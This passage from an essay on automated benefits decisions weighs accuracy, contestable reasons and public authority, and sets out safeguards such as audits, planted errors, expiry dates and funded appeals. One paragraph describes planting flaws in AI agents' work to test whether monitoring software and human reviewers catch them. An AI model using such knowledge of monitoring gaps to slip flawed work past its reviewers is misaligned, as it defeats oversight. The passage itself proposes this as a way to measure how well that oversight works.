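Still, an official's stated reason is useful even when it is not the whole cause of the decision. If a caseworker writes that she refused a claim because it was two weeks late, the claimant can show that it arrived on time, and the next claimant can ask for the same treatment. The caseworker can also hear an argument she had not considered and change her mind. A language model can write an equally good reason, but if a separate score produced the refusal, disproving the written reason may not change the decision. The claimant therefore needs the office to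 be required to withdraw a decision if the reason it gave turns out to be wrong.

### The refused claim

These arguments are about four different things: accuracy, reasons that a person can contest, someone who can be held responsible, and authority that comes from the public. People often group them under "accountability", but an institution can provide one without the others.

Suppose the software is more accurate than a caseworker, and it refuses the cleaner because her income is too high. It can list the two employers and the amounts, which gives her a reason she can contest. She needs someone who can hear her challenge and change the result, but that person need not have made the original decision.

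A person must be responsible for the decisions, because nobody can dismiss a program or question it before a parliamentary committee. The director is a better person to hold responsible than a reviewer with 23 seconds per claim, because the director chose the software, can pay for better checks and can compensate the people it harms. The legislature set the income limit and told the office to apply it, so software that does only this stays within the office's authority.

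This would change if the software refused her because people with similar work histories often turn out to be ineligible. Even if the prediction were accurate, and the office disclosed it and took responsibility for it, the office would have no authority to refuse her on that basis, because the legislature made income the test, not resemblance to other claimants. She also could not contest the prediction by showing her payslips.

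An ordinary refusal based on income therefore does not need a human decision, as long as a person hears challenges and the director answers for the system. An accusation of fraud needs more, because it depends on what the accused person intended and condemns her for it.

### The new eligibility rule

Suppose the office must decide how long people can stay with relatives and still count as homeless. Software might predict that raising the limit from 14 days to 30 would add 2,000 claimants, and estimate the cost, more accurately than the staff could. But no prediction can show whether the money should go to those claimants or to someone else.

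Coglianese and Lehr largely agree. They write that rules involve difficult choices about values, and that a learning algorithm cannot directly show what a new rule would cause because past data come from a world without that rule. They describe how the US workplace safety agency might simulate employers' responses to several possible rules and have the program select the one that best served the agency's goal. People would still have to choose the goal and the options.

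They would also have to put numbers on choices that officials now leave vague. Suppose the office considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment. If *p* is the chance that a claim is valid, refusing it has an expected harm of 3*p* and paying it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The office should therefore pay whenever *p* is above 25%. If the two errors were equally bad, it should pay only when *p* is above 50%. Whether to pay a claim between 25% and 50% depends on which ratio the office chooses, and a more accurate model does not help it choose. Coglianese and Lehr ask who should have the power to set such ratios, and warn agencies against leaving a model's design entirely to junior analysts.

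People comment on a proposed rule in the hope of changing someone's mind, so a person who can be persuaded has to read the objections and decide, even if a model could write excellent reasons for either of the limits being considered. Voters can then remove the minister who approved the rule.

Being more accurate does not give anyone the authority to make a rule. A university might draft a better homelessness rule than the office, but its draft would not bind anyone. Legislatures give agencies this authority partly because of their expertise, and Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies' legitimacy rests on faith in that expertise. If nobody at the office could explain why the limit is 30 days, one reason for letting the office choose it would be gone. The case for having a person decide is therefore much stronger for the rule than for the refusal, even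 if the software is better informed about both.

### What people accept

In surveys, many people say they dislike automated decisions in general, but their answers depend on how the question is asked. In the Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), 56% of 4,594 American adults considered automated risk scores unacceptable in parole decisions, while 42% considered them acceptable. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo and colleagues, 2020) asked a national sample of 958 people in the Netherlands about specific decisions in the media, health and justice. Participants worried about the risks of automation for society, but often rated AI decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Both studies came before most people had used a chatbot, so current attitudes may differ.

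Procedure also affects how fair a machine seems. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than doubts about whether the judge understood the person. If so, part of the preference for people could disappear as software improves. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese similarly suggests that the public may one day demand decisions by AI. But the participants in the experiments judged imagined cases, and someone who has just lost her rent money in a real one may feel differently.

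People also reject accurate tools in practice. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, used machine learning to find dangerous water pipes but abandoned it in 2018 under pressure from residents. When people made the choices instead, they found defective pipes far less often.

Acceptance is whether people will put up with an institution's decisions, while legitimacy is whether the institution has the right to impose them. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) examines whether arguments such as Danaher's can justify the common intuition that rule by an algorithm would be illegitimate. A survey can measure how widespread that intuition is, but not whether it is correct. People may reject a system that respects their rights, or comply with one that does not, as many Australians did when they paid Robodebt bills that the government had no right to send.

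## Which safeguards keep human control effective?

Even where software makes the decision, a claimant's chance to be heard and the director's responsibility can lapse unnoticed, just as careful reading can. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like human control after the actual control has weakened. It suggests checking, among other things, whether reviewers could change outcomes in practice. Several safeguards could help an institution pass that check, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

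### Justification before use

Green concluded from his survey of policies that human review is unreliable, and proposed "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in a written report and get the report approved by the public or an elected body.

The first question is whether an algorithm should be involved in the decision at all. Some uses may be unacceptable however accurate the software is, and Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates for a ban. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm has proved in tests. Green would let software do most or all of the deciding when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable. He would have people decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion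 and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and software would be used only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to have people review an algorithm's output must also show that they can do it. The agency would first test the arrangement on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who will do the job. After launch, it would keep collecting data, for instance on whether overrides differ by race. Green wants agencies to presume that human review doesn't work until tests show otherwise. As of 2022, he had found no policy that required such a test.

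The benefits office could test its reviewers on 1,000 old claims. Staff would first decide each claim by hand to establish the right answer, then give the claims to the reviewers along with the software's recommendations. At 45 minutes to decide a claim and 10 to check one, the test would take about 900 hours. The office would learn what share of the software's errors its reviewers recognise and how often they replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision, neither of which it can learn from an override rate.

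For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology. A department publishes a report on the technology, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and then votes. State and federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure that already applies to new rules. A director who has signed a public justification will find it harder to blame a reviewer when the system fails.

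### Delay and capture

San Diego adopted a similar law in 2022, after residents learned that the police had been using cameras in the city's streetlights. The City of San Diego's *Why City's Privacy Ordinance Needs Revisions* estimates that the approval process takes about six months for each technology, including nine community meetings. City staff then listed more than 300 technologies that met the law's definition, including Google Maps and newsletter software. The council would have had to approve about six a week to meet the law's one-year deadline.

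It passed only a handful. According to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024), the council moved the deadline back by three years and then exempted several categories from review, including police databases and security cameras. One member added an exemption for software that the police use to analyse data from approved or exempt sources. This software is close to the kind of tool Green most wants the public to examine.

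Delay thus gave officials a good argument for exemptions, and the departments under review, which also write the impact reports, had an interest in making it. Something similar happened in the federal government, which had told agencies to put safeguards on their "high-impact" AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short, and Veterans Affairs retired or pulled back four. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. That may have been reasonable, since Energy's included an office assistant, but agencies that classify their own systems can also reclassify them to avoid the safeguards.

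Green would reply to the charge of delay that his process is meant only for high-stakes uses. The benefits office has one system that decides claims, and six months is a short wait for software that may run for ten years. San Diego's trouble came largely from a definition that covered newsletters. The legislature could limit capture by naming the covered decisions itself, leaving the agency nothing to reclassify.

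Requiring approval may also lead police to drop some technologies before a vote. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, which wrote the model bill for such laws, says this has happened because police expected an overwhelming backlash. He is an advocate and gives no number, and abandoned purchases are hard to verify. San Diego's law has survived, and Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) describes a working process in which the privacy board has 90 days to examine each proposal before the council votes. Councils still depend on what vendors are willing to disclose, and Lawfare, which finds these laws promising, wants cities to stop vendors from hiding technologies behind nondisclosure agreements.

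### Random audits

Approval rests on tests done before launch, but the software, claimants and reviewers change afterwards. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and changes the system. Random audits are the main tool for systemic oversight. An auditor picks claims at random, works out the right answer to each, and compares it with the office's decision.

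Suppose auditors examine 300 random files and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of files. But this assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 60%, the 1% limit applies to the rate of recognised errors, 0.6*p*, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%. Across 100,000 claims, the upper limit rises from about 1,000 wrong decisions to about 1,700.

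At 45 minutes a file, auditing 300 files takes 225 hours. When there are errors to find, the audit gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 5% of all files contain errors, auditors who miss nothing would find about 15 in the sample, and the office could conclude that the rate is somewhere between 3% and 8%.

An audit sample can miss small groups entirely. If a fault affects 200 claimants a year, such as hotel workers whose employer files taxes under another name, a sample of 300 will miss all of them more than half the time. The office can draw extra files from groups it is worried about, but only if it has thought of them. Auditors who can see the software's answer may also be swayed by it, so they should decide without seeing it.

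An audit is an effective safeguard only if managers cannot ignore its results. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on AI, the UK regulator ICO tells organisations to document the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate, and to report results to senior management. It suggests that they return to manual review if performance falls below that standard, but lets each organisation set its own limit.

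### Planted errors

Besides auditing decisions, the office can test its reviewers by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to their queue and counting how many they catch. It uses invented claimants so that nobody loses money. Airports test their screeners in the same way, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags.

An override rate can be used to estimate how often the software is wrong if the catch rate is also known. If reviewers change 3% of recommendations, rarely change a correct one, and catch 60% of planted errors, the software is probably wrong in about 5% of cases. If they catch only 10% of planted errors, the same override rate suggests that the software is wrong in about 30% of cases.

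*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software development, recommends tracking both figures and holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This rule is too strict when the operator has seen only a small number of cases. If software is wrong on 1% of claims, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors has a better than even chance of overriding none of 100 claims. The rule becomes fair after about a thousand claims.

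Planted errors can also change how reviewers behave. In the earlier model of effort, reviewers gained from checking only if more than 8.3% of recommendations were wrong. An office whose software is wrong in 5% of cases could reach that level by planting about 36 errors per 1,000 real claims, as long as catching one earns the same credit as catching a real mistake. The office could also pay a bonus for each planted error caught, since it already knows the right answer. It would have to deduct something for wrong overrides, or a reviewer could collect every bonus by rejecting everything.

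Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of error that the office thinks to plant. Reviewers who recognise 90% of duplicated employers and 15% of misjudged medical conditions will look excellent if all the planted errors are duplicates. Evidence on reviewers is also scarce, even where the stakes are thought to be high. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to see how many get past both the monitoring software and the staff. Dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of those agents' activity, and nobody has published a comparable test of these reviewers.

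### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer who first sees a machine's recommendation to refuse starts from that answer when judging the case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. It would also measure how often they do this and how often their judgements differ from the machine's recommendations. Recording a judgement first makes it harder for reviewers to approve a recommendation without reading the case. The record also shows the office what its staff would have decided without the machine.

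Green cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which found that "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance on AI. This is encouraging, but an experiment cannot establish whether an office's staff will keep thinking through cases first for years. A tired reviewer can enter a quick guess, wait for the recommendation, and change the guess to match. Logging both answers would let the office detect this.

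If the software sends people only doubtful claims, reviewers can also infer its recommendation before opening a file. Mixing in ordinary claims helps, but gives reviewers more to read.

Staff time is the main limit. A reviewer who decides first has to do the whole job, so the office would need 75,000 hours to treat every claim this way, the same as it would need without software. The method suits random samples and accusations of fraud better than routine payments.

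### Software that may approve but not refuse

An office can save that effort by letting software pay a claim or place it in a queue on its own, while allowing only a person to refuse it. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) states such a rule for humanitarian aid, where the software ranks households for help and builds a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

The rule focuses reviewers' time where mistakes do the most harm, since a family can lose its home after a wrongful refusal, while the public can absorb a wrong payment. Employers often do the opposite. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on automated recruitment, describes managers who carefully assess the successful candidates' answers but reject low scorers with a click, so the people who most need a human reader don't get one.

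*AllotNet* has so far been trained only on an invented population, so it shows that a developer can build the rule into software, but not that the rule protects anyone. In this setting, when aid is limited, a household at the bottom of the queue may wait until the money runs out without anyone ever rejecting it. A benefits office could leave claimants waiting in the same way by understaffing the queue. The rule therefore needs a deadline, after which the office makes a provisional payment or a senior official has to explain the delay.

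Wrong payments need attention as well. Fraudsters will learn what the software approves, and random audits of approved claims deal with this problem. Honest claimants may face a demand for money years later, as Australians did under Robodebt. The law could stop the office from reclaiming money that it paid through its own mistake.

### Disclosure

None of these checks helps outsiders who do not know that software was involved. Dooling argued that people challenging a regulation usually cannot find out. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests asking the agency. His organisation, Governing for Impact, did this in a comment on a proposed rule about federal employees. It asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product and prompts it used, what the output was, and how staff used and checked that output.

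American law gives Ascher some support. Agencies must disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule, and an agency that relies on a computer model must explain its assumptions and methods. Ascher concedes that these duties may not cover every use of AI, such as polishing a preamble. Even then, an agency probably has to give a reasoned answer to a comment that makes the legal case for disclosure.

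Keeping prompts and drafts costs little. A duty to disclose can still produce a useless sentence, such as "staff may have used AI tools", and a yearly inventory of systems won't show which paragraphs of which rules those systems produced. For a benefits claimant, the useful disclosure is just the facts the software relied on, such as the hotel cleaner's two supposed employers.

Disclosure also needs someone with the power to act on it, since Robodebt outlived its exposure in the newspapers by almost three years.

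### Expiry dates

If a system's approval expires after two years, the system stops unless politicians vote to renew it, and the agency has to present evidence. Without an expiry date, it would normally keep running until they voted to end it. The digital rights group EFF recommends that city councils review their approvals of surveillance technology every year and decide whether to change or withdraw them. It also wants narrow emergency exemptions and a right for residents to sue.

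Federal agencies retired some tools in April 2026, which suggests that deadlines have had some effect. But the authority that sets a deadline can usually move it. The City of San Diego's *Ordinance O-21762* records that the council had extended the grace period for existing technology from one year to four. A council will do that whenever switching the system off looks worse than leaving it unexamined, so a deadline's credibility depends on how good the alternative to the software is.

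### Funded appeals

In the earlier example, one in ten wrongly refused claimants appealed and won. A clear letter and a free adviser might raise that share, though we don't know by how much. If it rose to four in ten, an office that had wrongly refused 1,900 people would correct 760 of those decisions instead of 190.

The person who hears an appeal must be able to change the result and should not have made the first decision. Some agencies do not yet meet these requirements. FedScoop found that the State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems.

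A successful appeal can help more people if the office looks for the cause of the error. When the cleaner proves that she has one job, staff can search the year's claims for other pairs of employers with identical amounts and correct them all, including those of people who never complained. But more funding won't make overpaid claimants appeal, and the work created by a surge of machine-written letters can exceed any budget.

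### Staying able to work by hand

An institution can do little about an expiry date, an audit limit or a dispute with its supplier if nobody can do the work without the software. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat this ability as a stock that shrinks without practice and that training refills only after a delay. In their example, staff lose 10% of their capability in each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, so an organisation that needs 1 unit of capability throughout must start with 1.372. An office that needs at least ten capable caseworkers would therefore need about fourteen on the day the software failed. Without that reserve, an office that waited until then to retrain people would be short of capable staff until the training took effect.

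Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status, and must complete 40 hours under supervision if they fall short. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted skill at a manual approach better than total experience did. Other research found that pilots who rely on automation retain their hand-control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is worrying for benefits offices because their work consists almost entirely of thinking.

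None of this proves that practice rules work. Gan and Gan acknowledge that existing studies do not isolate how a change in practice affects later performance. Someone also needs to track how often people practice. The US aviation regulator encouraged manual flying in 2013, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did it.

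### AI tools that help reviewers

Reviewers can use software of their own. It could speed up a check by finding the one relevant page in a long medical file, or search for other people harmed by a fault that an appeal revealed.

Adding a program that looks for errors is a bigger step, and its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first program. If it catches 80% of the 5,000 errors, 1,000 remain. But suppose 3,000 of the errors come from faults in the tax data, which the checker also reads. Where the data wrongly show two employers, the checker makes the same mistake as the first program and passes the claim. If it misses all 3,000 and catches 80% of the other 2,000, 3,400 errors remain. Reviewers may also trust those claims more than before because two programs agree.

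Buying the checker from another supplier may not help, since language models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may misread a rule in the same way. Checking against a separate source of facts, such as payroll records or a call to the hotel, is safer. The office can test for shared blind spots by planting errors in the data itself and seeing whether either program flags them.

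A checker that works very well creates a different risk, because staff may stop practising and lose the skill to catch errors themselves. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation detects 86.8% of errors with a mediocre checker and 99.3% with an excellent one, but with the excellent one it no longer finds routine practice worth paying for. When the checker first fails, staff who had the excellent one catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff who had the mediocre one. The managers in the model foresee this loss and accept it because practice costs more on average than it saves. The figures come from chosen assumptions rather than a real office, and the gap narrows to 6 points within ten periods as staff retrain. But the model shows why a sensible director might let staff lose the skill unless a rule requires practice.

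### Eight people for 100,000 claims

Suppose the benefits office lets its software pay claims but not refuse them. The software proposes paying 80,000 claims and refusing 20,000, and its 5,000 errors are split equally between the two groups. A person spends 15 minutes deciding each proposed refusal, using both the claim and the tax record. Staff also decide 2,000 random claims before seeing the software's answer, which audits the software and gives them practice deciding claims themselves.

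| Task | Amount | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding proposed refusals | 20,000 at 15 minutes | 5,000 |
| Deciding random claims unaided, with a second opinion on about 200 disagreements | 2,200 at 45 minutes | 1,650 |
| Preparing and reviewing planted errors | 400 at 30 minutes | 200 |
| Hearing appeals | 5,000 at 45 minutes | 3,750 |
| Writing the public justification and yearly report | | 800 |
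| Total | | 11,400 |

This work takes just over seven reviewers at 1,600 hours each, so the office hires eight. They cost €400,000, the licence costs €500,000, and independent advice for claimants costs €100,000. The total of €1 million is €300,000 more than the office spent when it had four hurried reviewers, but less than half the €2.35 million it would pay caseworkers to decide everything.

One in eight proposed refusals is wrong. At that rate, under the model of effort, a check is worth exactly the 15 minutes it takes, and the 400 planted errors raise its value to about 17 minutes. If reviewers recognise 60% of the 2,500 wrongful refusals, the office still issues 1,000, and appeals might correct 400 of those. Nearly all the 2,500 wrongful payments go uncorrected. The office has chosen to tolerate them and should admit this in its public justification.

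If all eight people fell ill for a week, about 1,540 payments would still go out, about 48 of them wrong, and about 385 possible refusals would wait. Payments are therefore under human-assisted machine governance. Refusals are under machine-assisted human governance, provided that people write one line of explanation whether they agree or disagree with the software, and that neither choice counts against them in any target. Only people change the income limit and the 14-day rule on staying with relatives.

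The approval expires after two years. If the legislature does nothing, the software loses its authority to pay claims, leaving eight people with 100,000 claims a year when they can decide only about 17,000 by hand. They could handle the most urgent cases and train recruits, but the legislature would be under heavy pressure to renew the approval, whatever the audits had found.
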